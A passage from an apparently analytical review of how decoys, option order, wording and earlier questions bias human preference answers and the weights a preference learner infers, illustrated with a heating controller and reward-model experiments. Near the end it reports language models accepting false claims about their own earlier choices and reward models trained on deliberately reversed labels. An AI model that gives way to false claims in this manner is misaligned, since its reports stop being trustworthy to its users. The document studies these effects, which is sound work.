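The distinction greatly changes the expected effect. In one population of heating users, everyone has a utility gap of zero, and the push of 0.4 euros raises the share choosing the warmer policy by 9.9 points, as calculated earlier. In a second population, half the users favour the warmer policy and half the cooler one, each by 3 euros. The split is again 50–50, but the same push raises the warmer policy's share by only 1.8 points, to 51.8%. An experimenter who mistook the second population for the first would conclude that the push was tiny.

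In 1982 Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. Leaving aside the few choices of a decoy, 80% were the same on both occasions. If every student had chosen at random each time, in proportion to each product's overall share, about 58% would have matched. Many students evidently had a favourite, although some may have remembered their earlier answer. Of the 109 choices that differed, 69 were for the target when the decoy was present and 40 were for the competitor. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller change than the 9.2 points between groups. Huber and colleagues attribute the smaller change to carry-over from the first session.

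Shares can also hide effects on individuals. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* demonstrates that context effects in individuals only sometimes add up to an effect in the population. If a decoy pushes some people towards the target and others away from it, the target's overall share may not change. A preference learner builds a separate model of each user, so both shifts would end up in its models.

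### Experiments that vary the gap

Testing the claim about indifference requires experiments that vary the gap in preference between the options. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) called the results of earlier tests mixed and measured people's initial preferences. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2017) reports that they found these preferences predicted the extent of the effect. Other experimenters adjusted gambles until each participant valued them equally, which ensures a close choice but provides no less close choices for comparison.

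Farmer and colleagues varied the gap in expected value between two lotteries. In one pair with no gap, one lottery offered a 68% chance of winning 25 points and the other a 20% chance of winning 85, so both were worth 17 points on average. In other pairs, the averages differed by 3, 6 or 9 points. A third lottery, the decoy, had the same prize as one of the two (the target, as opposed to the competitor) but a 10% lower chance of winning. Participants saw the chances and prizes as grids of coloured squares and had five seconds to inspect them. Each pair appeared eight times with each lottery as the target. The researchers measured the decoy's effect as the proportion of choices that went to the target minus the proportion that went to the competitor.

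The second column of the table gives the results for the 42 participants in the analysis as Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its standard deviation across people. The last column shows the calculated values that a constant push would produce. The calculation assumes that the spread across people was the same at every gap and takes answer precision from the first and last measurements.

| Gap in expected value (points) | Measured effect (d) | Effect predicted by a constant push (d) |
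|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 (fitted) |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.17 (fitted) |

The effects at 0 and 3 points were significant, and those at 6 and 9 were not. The overall decline with the gap was also significant (p = 0.026). This supports the claim that decoys change more answers near indifference. It doesn't show that the push is larger there, because a constant push, weakened only by the factor p(1 − p), fits the four effects closely. With 42 people, each d has a standard error of about 0.16, so the effects at 6 and 9 points could be zero or as large as the effect at 3.

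Expected value is only a stand-in for utility. A cautious person prefers the 68% chance of 25 points to the 20% chance of 85, so the choice is not close for that person even though the expected values are equal. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), in *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect*, avoided this problem by fixing the value of each option. They gave 202 students money to buy paint for a wall and let them keep what they did not spend. Each offer showed a price and a shape representing the area one bucket would cover. The decoy had the same shape and size as the target but cost more. Over 18 tasks, the target ranged from about 9.6 euros worse than the competitor to about 9.5 euros better.

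Crosetto and Gaudeul then fitted an S-shaped curve to each student's choices and estimated the price difference at which the student would choose the target half the time, which directly measures the context push. On average, students chose the target more often than not until it was 8% more expensive than the competitor, or 14.9% excluding choices of the decoy. At equal value, the chance of choosing the target was 53.9%, or 57.9% excluding decoy choices.

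The decoy's effect looks large in money but small in answers because the students judged areas poorly. According to the fitted curve, a 10% advantage in payoff would raise the chance of choosing an option by only about 5 percentage points. The less precisely people choose, the more money it takes to shift their answers by a given amount. It is therefore hard to infer the error in euros from a decoy effect in percentage points without also estimating β.

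The curve has one push for each student and assumes that it is the same at every gap. A test of the claim about weak preferences would have to establish this by letting the push vary with the gap and checking whether a constant push fits worse.

### When the trade-off is hard

There is a theoretical reason to expect a larger push near indifference. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model a person who doesn't know the value of each option exactly and receives a noisy signal about which of two is better. The signal becomes more precise as this ratio grows:

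ease of comparison = |difference in value| / dissimilarity

Dissimilarity is a distance between the options across their attributes. In the heating example, it can be measured as the sum of the absolute differences in value on each objective. The ratio then reaches its maximum of 1 when one option dominates the other, so there is no trade-off.

Suppose the controller offers three policies: a warmer one with five extra hours of heating for 10 euros, a cooler one with no extra heating, and a decoy with five extra hours for 13 euros. The warmer policy and the decoy differ by 3 euros on cost and by nothing on comfort, so the ratio is 3/3 = 1 and the comparison is trivial. The warmer policy provides comfort worth 10 euros more than the cooler one but also costs 10 euros more, so the ratio is 0/20 and the user learns nothing from comparing them. The ratio for the decoy and the cooler policy is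 3/23, or about 0.13, so comparing them is nearly as unhelpful.

If the user ignores that last weak signal, they know only that the warmer policy beats the decoy. If all three options were equally likely to be the best at first, the warmer one is now the best with probability two thirds and the cooler one with probability one third. Choosing the warmer policy is therefore sensible when the user can't tell directly which of the two is better. At a lower price, the user can see that the warmer policy is better, so the decoy adds less information. In this model, the decoy's push shrinks as the gap grows, so its effect on answers should decline more steeply than the S-shaped curve alone implies.

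The size of the trade-off matters as well as the utility gap. If the user values an hour at 2 euros, one extra hour for 1 euro and ten extra hours for 19 euros both have a gap of 1 euro, but their ratios are 0.33 and 0.026. The larger trade-off is much harder to judge, so a decoy should influence it more. The model also weakens the case for using large trade-offs to gain information. If the user values an hour at 2.05 euros instead, the ratio is 0.012 both for one hour at 2 euros and for ten hours at 20 euros. The two questions would then be equally informative, whereas under the logistic choice model with a fixed β, the ten-hour question is a hundred times as informative.

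Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on large sets of pairwise choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries, and payments at different dates. When people faced the same problem again, they answered inconsistently 15 percentage points more often at the highest level of difficulty than at the lowest. Closeness to indifference could not fully explain this difference, which is evidence that trade-off size has its own effect. The model's account of decoys has less support, because their experiments tested pairwise choices and valuations, and they take the decoy effect itself from earlier research such as the 1982 study.

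For a query with two options, the model predicts noisy but unbiased answers. A difficult trade-off would slow learning but would not bias the weights. Any consistent bias toward one option would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the order or wording of the options.

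## How order, wording and earlier questions move a close choice

A controller that offers only pairs has no decoys, but it still has to put one option first, choose words to describe both, and ask its questions one after another. Making a choice might also change what the user prefers next time. Experimenters have studied all of these influences, but few measured how close each choice was for the person making it.

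### Position and order

A choice between identical objects is as close as a choice can be. In Nisbett and Wilson's "stocking case" (1977), 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Philosophers and psychologists have often taken this as evidence that people can't observe their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this interpretation is mistaken about what introspection should be expected to reveal. Either way, a designer can't rule out a position effect by asking users whether they noticed one.

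The stocking experiment shows how often position can decide a choice when nothing else does, but not how strong a preference it can override. A shopper who breaks ties by taking the last pair might abandon that habit for a difference of one cent, or only for a difference of several dollars, and choices among identical stockings can't reveal which. Another 378 shoppers, who judged four different nightgowns, also chose the right-most one disproportionately often, but nobody measured how much each shopper preferred one gown to another.

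Evans, Holmes and colleagues, in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, varied the order of options in time instead of space. Students saw three rectangles, one after another for a second each, and picked the one they thought had the largest area. Two had equal areas, one tall and one wide. In the second of two experiments, the third rectangle was smaller than both and favoured neither, so it was not a decoy in the usual sense. When it appeared between the equal pair, the rectangle shown last took about 62% of the choices that went to that pair. When it appeared last, the later of the equal pair took about 59%. When it appeared first, the equal pair split those choices almost evenly.

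For the heating user, 62% at a gap of zero corresponds to a push of half a euro. Evans and colleagues attribute the pattern to memory of the first rectangle fading by the time people choose. The direction of the effect depends on the display. In their first experiment, which used a true decoy, the target received 40% of the choices between it and the competitor when the order was target, decoy, competitor. In older data with all three rectangles on the screen at once, the target received 62% with the same order from left to right. Both experiments tested order only on equal areas, so there are no clear choices to compare with these results.

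Order seems to matter less when people compare texts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports human judgments of paired responses written by language models. Annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%, about what a push of 10 cents would produce in the heating example at zero gap. That figure pools close and clear pairs, and part of it may reflect real quality, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Each response also has a separate helpfulness score on a five-point scale, which gives a rough measure of closeness. But annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, so equal scores don't reliably identify close calls.

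*PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and machine judgments of text in several languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the two options swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. This suggests that order has little effect overall, but it doesn't show how much order affects close calls. If one pair in ten were a close call and position decided every one of them, 90% of the verdicts would still stay the same. The annotators could also decline to pick a winner, and did so in 47% of the cases where both responses contained fabrications, so some close calls may not have produced a choice. Language models acting as judges are much more sensitive to order. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided about 41% of the pairs they judged, so their results are a poor guide to human users.

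### How a starting bias decides a close choice

Evidence-accumulation models explain why position could matter most near indifference. In these models, a running total starts between two thresholds, one for each option, and the person chooses the option whose threshold it reaches first. The total drifts towards the better option's threshold at a speed proportional to the utility gap, while random noise pushes it in both directions. If the gap is large, the drift carries the total to the better option's threshold from almost any starting point, but if there is no gap, only noise moves the total, and it tends to reach the nearer threshold first.

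Suppose the warmer policy's threshold is at +1 and the cooler policy's at −1, the drift is v, the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and the total starts at z. Then:

P(warmer) = (1 − exp(−2v(1 + z))) / (1 − exp(−4v))

If the total starts halfway, at z = 0, this simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−2v)), which is the logistic choice model with β × gap equal to 2v. The heating user's β is 1, so the drift v is half the gap. Suppose reading the warmer policy first moves the start to z = 0.2, a fifth of the way to that policy's threshold. The last column of the table converts the resulting change into a context push.

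| Utility gap (euros) | Chooses warmer, start at 0 | Chooses warmer, start at 0.2 | Change (points) | Equivalent push (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.8% | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.6% | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 2.3 | 0.67 |

The head start changes the most answers at indifference, but the equivalent push in euros grows with the gap. To choose the cooler policy by mistake, the total now has to move 1.2 units against the drift instead of 1, and the extra distance matters more when the drift is strong. If order works this way, a learner that corrects for it by subtracting a fixed number of euros will correct too little when the user has a clear favourite, although order changes few answers there.

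Extra attention works differently. In one family of these models, the option that the person is not looking at counts for only a fraction θ of its value. If the user looks at option A for slightly more than half the time, with δ as the excess, the average drift is the same as if the gap had changed by:

push = 2δ(1 − θ)/(1 + θ) × (value of A + value of B)

The push is 0.4 euros when both policies are worth 10 euros, θ = 0.5 and 53% of looking time goes to the warmer one. It is 0.8 euros if both are worth 20 euros. The push therefore depends on the combined value of the options and not on the gap between them, provided that looking time doesn't depend on the gap either. It still changes more answers near indifference, but only because the S-shaped curve is steepest there.

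Neither mechanism makes the push itself larger when the choice is close, but Shubatt and Yang's account of decoys does. The experiments on order described above don't vary how close the choice is, so they can't show which of these predictions is right.

### Exchange rates from earlier questions

Each question also gives the user an idea of what things cost. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky tested whether the prices people have seen affect their later choices. Two groups of about 50 students first made three choices between personal computers. Extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for one group and 50 cents for the other. Both groups then chose from the same two pairs of computers, in which extra memory cost $2 per kilobyte. The group that had seen the high price chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. Simonson and Tversky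 call this effect background contrast, meaning that an offer looks better after offers with a worse exchange rate, and vice versa.

They point out that a computer buyer might reasonably take the earlier prices as information about the market. They therefore ran a second version with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or compact discs, and one student drawn at random received the gift they had picked. In the earlier choices, each extra coupon cost either $15 or $5 in cash, and in the final choice it cost $10. Students chose the gift with more coupons 53% of the time after the $15 rate and 27% of the time after the $5 rate, although a coupon buys the same book in either case. If all the students had the same preferences, that difference would equal 1.1 euros for the heating user, or about 0.56 euros on either side of the midpoint. The average decoy in the 1982 experiment was worth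 0.37 euros.

A single earlier question was enough to shift the final choice. In a shorter version, about 110 students per group made one choice before the final pair, and 62% or 32% then chose the computer with more memory, depending on which pair they had seen first. Those first questions were easy, since 91% of one group and 94% of the other chose their group's more popular option. A learner that asks easy questions to avoid context effects may therefore create one in the close choice that follows.

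An adaptive controller chooses the earlier questions itself. Suppose one controller starts with an estimate of 2.50 euros per hour and offers five hours for 12.50 euros. The user, who values an hour at 2 euros, will probably refuse, so the controller tries 10 euros, which looks cheap by comparison. A second controller starts at 1.50 euros per hour and offers the five hours for 7.50 euros. The user accepts, so it moves up to 10 euros, which now looks expensive. If the comparison makes the 10-euro offer seem 0.56 euros better or worse, the same user accepts it 64% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. The more likely answer in each case pulls the estimate back towards where that controller started.

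This feedback is an inference. Simonson and Tversky fixed their earlier questions in advance, and their exchange rates for the gifts were 50% above and below the final one, compared with 25% here, so the actual effect might be smaller. They also did not measure how close the final choice was for each student. They expected weaker effects when people have well-established preferences, such as a brand they always buy, but did not test this.

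### Wording and the strength of a preference

Opinion surveys come closer to a test, because researchers can ask people how firmly they hold a view. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. A random half of the respondents heard one version of a question, and the rest heard a version with different wording, a different order of answers or a different question before it. Respondents also said how certain they were, how strongly they felt, or how important the issue was to them. A combined analysis found no overall difference between firm and less firm opinions in how much these changes affected answers (p = 0.82). Firm opinions were affected less in 15 of 31 tests and more in the other 16, although pollsters had assumed for decades that firm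 opinions resist such changes.

Three of the experiments show why the choice of scale matters. The last column of the table gives the shift in log-odds. A constant push changes the log-odds by the same amount, β times the push, at every gap.

| What changed | Group | Share giving the answer, by version | Change (points) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oil will be used up" read first or last | Very certain | 7.8% / 16.7% | 8.9 | 0.86 |
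| | Not very certain | 28.7% / 47.0% | 18.3 | 0.79 |
| "Allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | Very certain | 68.7% / 85.7% | 17.0 | 1.00 |
| | Found it difficult | 56.9% / 75.5% | 18.6 | 0.85 |
| Abortion question asked before or after one about a birth defect | Very certain | 68.1% / 58.0% | 10.1 | 0.44 |
| | Found it difficult | 67.8% / 39.9% | 27.9 | 1.15 |

In the oil question, the order of the answers moved twice as many uncertain people as certain ones. The two groups shifted by about the same amount in log-odds, but the uncertain group was closer to an even split, where the same shift changes more answers. A designer would therefore conclude that certainty protects people from order effects if they counted changed answers, but not if they estimated the shift in log-odds. Farmer and colleagues found a similar pattern for decoys in choices between lotteries.

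The abortion question looks like an exception, and in that survey the difference between the certain and uncertain groups was significant. Three repetitions did not confirm it. The changes for the certain and uncertain groups were 15.1 and 17.8 points in the first, 7.6 and 12.1 in the second, and 25.0 and 22.0 in the third. When Krosnick and Schuman repeated the question about speeches, the wording shifted the answers of people with strong feelings by 21.7 points and had no effect on the others.

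Offering a middle answer did affect people with weaker views more consistently. When interviewers offered the option of keeping the penalties for marijuana "about the same", it drew an extra 23.2% of the people with weaker feelings and 9.5% of those with stronger ones, and two further experiments showed the same pattern. This suggests that adding an "about equal" button to a preference query will mostly remove answers from users who don't care much, who may not be the users near indifference.

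Firmness is not the same as a utility gap, which limits what the surveys can establish. One heating user might be quite certain that five hours for 10 euros is an even trade, and another might be torn because they feel strongly about both comfort and money. The results also depend on how firmness is measured. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, found that for one of two issues, earlier questions had more effect on people with weak attitudes. In a further experiment, the difference appeared when several questions measured strength but not when a single one did. Yet the combined index that Bassili and Krosnick (2000) tried in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?* did not reliably predict who was susceptible. Different aspects of strength mattered for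 different effects, so a single confidence rating after each query is unlikely to show a designer which answers context has moved.

Being torn between two things one wants may matter separately from being close to indifferent. Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010), in *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, asked 200 students to write about either their hopes or their duties, and then to choose among apartments, laptops and other products. Some products traded off two attributes that both suited the frame of mind induced by the writing. For example, students thinking about duties chose between camcorders that differed in weight and battery life. Students favored the middle option more strongly under this kind of conflict in 21 of 32 comparisons (p < 0.005). Levav and colleagues did not measure utility gaps, and their menus had three options, so applying the result to pairs is a guess. The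 result is consistent with Shubatt and Yang's finding on trade-off size, and people may rely on context more when their objectives conflict more strongly.

Dropping users who answer inconsistently doesn't solve the problem either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points out of 100. Inconsistent people evidently lean toward different answers than the rest, as well as being less reliable.

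### Whether choosing changes the preference

Answering a close question might also change the user's preferences. In Brehm's 1956 experiment, women rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the products again. The chosen product rose in their ratings and the rejected one fell, and the gap widened more when the first ratings had been close. Psychologists took this to mean that people justify a hard choice by coming to like what they chose. If so, a heating user who narrowly picks warmth will value it more afterwards, and asking about close calls will change the weights the learner is trying to measure.

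Chen and Risen objected that the design would produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two products the same first rating usually still likes one more than the other. The choice reveals which one, and the second rating, with fresh errors, tends to favor the chosen product.

The size of this artefact is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the true difference between two products is normally distributed around the difference d in the first ratings, with a standard deviation of s, and that people always choose the product they truly prefer. The average gap in favour of the chosen product then grows between the first and second ratings by:

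apparent change = 0.80 × s × exp(−d²/(2s²))

With s equal to one rating point, the apparent change is 0.80 points for products with equal first ratings, 0.48 when the ratings differ by one point, and 0.01 when they differ by three. The artefact is largest in close choices, where the theory of self-justification also predicts the most real change, so Brehm's comparison of close with clear choices can't separate the artefact from real change.

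To correct for this, Chen and Risen added a control group that rated the options twice before choosing. This group's ratings of the options they later chose and rejected also moved apart, although they had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause it. Any real effect of choosing is therefore the difference between this group and one that chose after the first rating but before the second. Later experiments with such a control have generally still found some effect, but a smaller one than the classic design implies.

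The artefact isn't a problem for a preference learner. Under the logistic choice model, if a user picks the warmer policy in a close choice, that is evidence that they value warmth a little more than the estimate implied. The learner should then expect later answers to lean the same way, even if the user's weights never change. Consistent answers after a close choice therefore don't show that the question changed the user's preferences. It is also uncertain whether a real change would carry over from a toaster to a trade-off between comfort and money, because the women rated particular products and not the importance of their attributes.

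## Calculating the error in the learned weights

A context effect causes an error in the learned weights when the learner's model omits it. In the heating controller's model, the chance of choosing the warmer policy depends only on wq − c, where w is the value of an hour, which the controller is learning. The user's answers depend on 2q − c plus the context effect. All the figures for this controller are calculated from the logistic choice model, not measured on real users.

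### A constant push

Suppose the push is 0.4 euros for every offer, because the controller always lists the warmer policy first. If every offer adds the same number of hours, the controller's model reproduces the user's answers exactly when wq = 2q + 0.4, so it learns:

learned value of an hour = 2 + 0.4/q

This gives 2.40 euros per hour for offers of one hour, 2.08 for five hours and 2.04 for ten. The push raises the price at which the user is indifferent by 40 cents whatever the size of the offer, and the controller divides those 40 cents by the number of hours. Estimating β as well wouldn't help, because the push shifts the S-shaped curve sideways without changing its slope.

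When close calls differ in size, the larger ones affect the learned value more. Summing over the offers, that value is roughly 2 + 0.4 × Σq/Σq². An even mix of one-hour and ten-hour offers gives 2.044, almost the same as the 2.04 from ten-hour offers alone. No single value fits both sizes, and a learner could use that mismatch to estimate the push.

The error is the same whether the questions are close calls or clear cases. A push of 0.4 euros multiplies the odds of choosing the warmer policy by about 1.5 at every gap, from 1:1 to 1.5:1 at indifference and from 20:1 to 30:1 at a gap of 3 euros. As the earlier table shows, this changes 9.9 answers in a hundred at indifference and only 1.5 at a gap of 3 euros. But the learner converts these changes into euros by dividing them by the curve's slope, which is 25 percentage points per euro at indifference and about 4 at a gap of 3 euros. The result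 is about 0.4 euros in both cases. A controller that offered five hours only at 7 euros would also learn 2.08, but it would need more answers.

Statisticians have long modelled order effects as a fixed shift in log-odds. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) traces this model to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and applies it to the advantage of playing white in chess. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) calls the same model multiplicative, because the order effect multiplies a competitor's strength. Utilities are measured on the log scale, where multiplication becomes addition, so a designer who chooses a "multiplicative" order effect from such a package gets a constant shift.

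Survey analysts make the same mistake as the controller when they leave out a constant for each position on the screen. Rose, Borriello and colleagues (2020), in *The role of constants in discrete choice models*, had 2,136 Australians choose among three hypothetical vaccines and the option of no vaccine. The first two vaccines took 38% and 39% of the choices and the third took 16%. Without a constant for each vaccine's position, a model could fit this imbalance only through the weights on price, side effects and the other attributes. Adding the constants cut the estimated willingness to pay for every attribute by between 37% and 47%. For one more percentage point of effectiveness, it fell from $23.62 to $13.32. The difference was significant only for effectiveness. Reading order may not have caused the imbalance, since the vaccines shown in the three positions also had different average attributes.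 Still, the percentage correction is about ten times the 4% error in a learned value of 2.08.

### Pushes that depend on the offer

A context can also change the weight. Suppose a question that mentions cold mornings leads the user to value an hour at 2.08 euros while answering. The push is now 0.08q, which is 0.4 euros for five hours and 0.8 for ten. The controller learns 2.08 from offers of any size, so larger trade-offs no longer reduce the error.

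The extra 8 cents may not be an error. The learned value of 2.08 is the right one to act on if the user also thinks of cold mornings when living with the controller, but it is too high if only the questionnaire brings them to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues caution that answers constructed on the spot don't carry over cleanly to new contexts.

Glickman proposes another way the push could vary with the options. In his chess model, white's advantage can grow with the average strength of the two players, even if the difference between them stays the same. In the heating example, the push would then depend on the combined value of the two policies, as it does in the model of attention described earlier. Among 11,802 decisive games between tournament players, white's log-odds of winning may have risen slightly with the players' average rating, but Glickman calls the result inconclusive.

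A third kind of push fades as the gap grows. Rose and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on a left-to-right rule when a choice is difficult, and Shubatt and Yang's account of decoys leads to the same pattern. Suppose the push is 40 cents at indifference and halves with each euro of gap, leaving 5 cents at a gap of 3 euros. The table compares what the controller learns from the three kinds of push.

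| Push towards the warmer policy | Close calls, 1 hour | Close calls, 5 hours | Close calls, 10 hours | Gap of 3 euros, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.4 euros | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| Proportional: 0.08 euros per hour | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Fading: 0.4 euros, halving with each euro of gap | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.01 |

Close calls produce a larger error in the learned value than clear ones only with the fading push. The figures for close calls assume that the controller asks at the user's true indifference price. If it follows its own estimate, it raises the price until the user accepts half the time. For five hours, that price is 10.32 euros, where a push of 32 cents exactly cancels the gap from the true indifference price, and the controller learns a value of 2.06 euros per hour.

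Some pushes probably grow with the gap instead. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) argues that price cues distort answers less when they are close to what the person would really pay. Suppose seeing a price draws the user's valuation a fifth of the way towards it. Five hours priced at 13 euros then feel worth 10.60 instead of 10, and the same hours priced at 7 feel worth 9.40. Both gaps shrink from 3 euros to 2.40, while an offer at 10 euros is unaffected. The user seems less precise, with a β of 0.8, but a controller that asks equally often on both sides still learns 2 euros. The head start in the evidence-accumulation model also grows with the gap, but it favours the warmer policy on both sides, so questions at a gap of 3 euros would give 2.13.

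### Why more answers do not help

Each answer at indifference carries β²/4 units of statistical information about the price of indifference. With β = 1, the standard error of that price after n close calls is therefore:

standard error = 2/√n euros

The push shifts the estimated price by 0.4 euros however many questions the controller asks. The two quantities are equal at n = 25. The table shows the estimate for five-hour offers, whose true price of indifference is 10 euros.

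| Close calls answered | Standard error (euros) | Bias (euros) | Typical total error (euros) | Chance that a 95% interval contains 10 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2% |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared noise and the squared bias. Going from 100 answers to 400 reduces it by only 4 cents, but halves the width of the controller's interval, which then almost always excludes the true price. A thermostat that asks one question a day, the limit in Shann and Seuken's design, would collect 25 answers within a month and 100 in a little over three months. The user study by Bıyık and colleagues used only 15 questions for each criterion. For the heating user, 15 close calls would leave a standard error of 52 cents, so noise would still be larger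 than the bias.

More generally, bias exceeds noise after n = 4/(β × push)² questions. If the push is constant, larger offers don't change this number, because they reduce the bias and the standard error per hour by the same factor. If the push is instead proportional to the hours offered, at 0.08 euros per hour, bias exceeds noise after about six questions on ten-hour offers but only after 625 on one-hour offers. Selecting questions by information gain favors ten-hour offers, so the controller would become confident in 2.08 about a hundred times as fast as with one-hour offers.

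Keeping a probability for every candidate value doesn't protect a Bayesian learner from this error. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) cite a standard result, due to Berk (1966), that when a learner's model is wrong, its predictions approach those of the model's best-fitting member as representative answers accumulate. The candidate 2.08 predicts the heating user's answers better than 2 does, so its probability grows.

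The wrong value that fits best can depend on the questions, as with the fading push. Sloman and colleagues simulated people who accepted or refused gambles according to prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The learner used a classical expected utility model instead. It predicted choices across all 200 gambles less well when it selected questions for information gain than when it drew them at random. With the right model, both methods were equally accurate. Assuming noisier choices reduced the harm from using the wrong model. For the heating controller and a constant push, that assumption would leave the estimate for five hours at 10.40 euros but widen the interval around it.

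### What a wrong weight costs

When two options are nearly equal, picking the worse one directly costs the user very little. If the warmer policy is 10 cents worse and the user picks it because it came first, the user loses at most 10 cents. But the controller also learns a weight from that choice and applies it to other decisions, so the total loss can be larger.

With a learned value of 2.08, the controller wrongly buys q hours whenever they cost between 2q and 2.08q euros. The loss per decision is at most 0.08q euros, or 0.4 euros for five hours and 8 euros for a 100-hour contract.

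The average loss is much smaller than the maximum. If the price per hour is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3 euros, the controller decides wrongly in 4% of cases and loses half the maximum on average when it does. For decisions about 100 hours, the average loss over all decisions, right and wrong, is 16 cents. This average grows with the square of the error. A controller that learned 2.40 from one-hour questions would have an error five times as large, decide wrongly in 20% of cases and lose an average of 4 euros per decision, 25 times as much. The objection therefore has some force when the error is 8 cents but little when it is 40 cents.

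These averages assume that prices are unrelated to the controller's error. But a controller that searches many policies for the highest score will tend to pick policies with a lot of heating, because the overvalued hours inflate their scores. For a related reason, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in the weights and not the loss it causes. Some environments amplify small errors, so no one can bound the loss without knowing where a system will use the weights.

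They do bound the error in the weights. They first prove that an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can cause a very large error, but their construction distorts exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe. Under a smoothness condition, a more reassuring result holds:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/k) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities lie from the model's. The constant k is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood, so it is small when answers barely depend on the weights. Their theorem concerns demonstrated behaviour, and a single choice between two options is a simple case of this. For a push of 0.4 euros at indifference, the divergence is 0.0196. If the controller considers values between 1.5 and 2.5 euros an hour, then by the bound the error is at most 41 cents for one-hour offers and 15 cents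 for five-hour offers. The actual errors are 40 and 8 cents. A small push therefore causes a large error in the learned weights only when the options differ so little that the weights hardly affect the answer.

### What reversed answers add

Experiments on the reward models used to train language models seem to show far greater damage from errors on close pairs. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices to score responses. Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* reports three experiments that tested human annotators, language models acting as judges, and reward models.

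In the first, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses written by an AI system. After four of the choices, a page asked the workers to justify their selection but showed them the response they had rejected. The workers failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 workers missed all four. But many had not fully accepted the swap, since only 21% of the justifications drew on the substituted response, while 34.5% drew on the response the worker had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to trace. The page also never showed the two responses side by side.

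The experiment altered the record after people had chosen, so it doesn't measure a context push. It also doesn't show whether swaps were harder to notice in close pairs. It does suggest that a message from a heating controller, such as "you chose the warmer policy", wouldn't reliably make users notice a wrongly recorded answer.

In the second experiment, fifteen language models chose between responses and were then told, calmly, that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their preference was "weak". However, Wu classified a preference as weak when it went against the human label, and a model can disagree with the human label without being close to indifferent.

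The third experiment trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after reversing some of the labels. The data contains 160,800 pairs of responses, each labeled with a human's choice. Reversing 30% of the labels had very different effects depending on which pairs they belonged to. The figures are for the smaller of two network types.

| Labels reversed | Preference flip rate |
|---|---|
| 30%, chosen at random | 20% |
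| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 44% |

The paper doesn't formally define the flip rate, but it lists "agreement with the 0% swap baseline" in its methods, so the rate is probably the share of test pairs that a model ranks differently from one trained on the original labels. On that reading, a rate near 50% means the two models agree about as often as they would by chance. The rate doesn't measure disagreement with people or error in a weight, and a reversal between two nearly equal scores counts as much as one between very different scores.

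It is also unclear which pairs counted as "close". Wu selected the pairs with the lowest margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the margin is signed, the lowest values belong to pairs on which the model disagrees with the annotator, not to ties. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted the same data by signed margin, averaged over ten reward models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. When they reversed the labels of the lowest fifth and retrained on those pairs, the model improved.

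If Wu ignored the sign, the selected pairs were closer to real ties, but the results are still hard to reconcile. Wu argues that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns, whereas Wang and colleagues found that models trained only on pairs with a margin near zero were right about half the time, so they learned almost nothing from those labels. Wu reversed part of a full training set, while Wang and colleagues trained on separate subsets, and neither experiment settles how much a reward model learns from close pairs.

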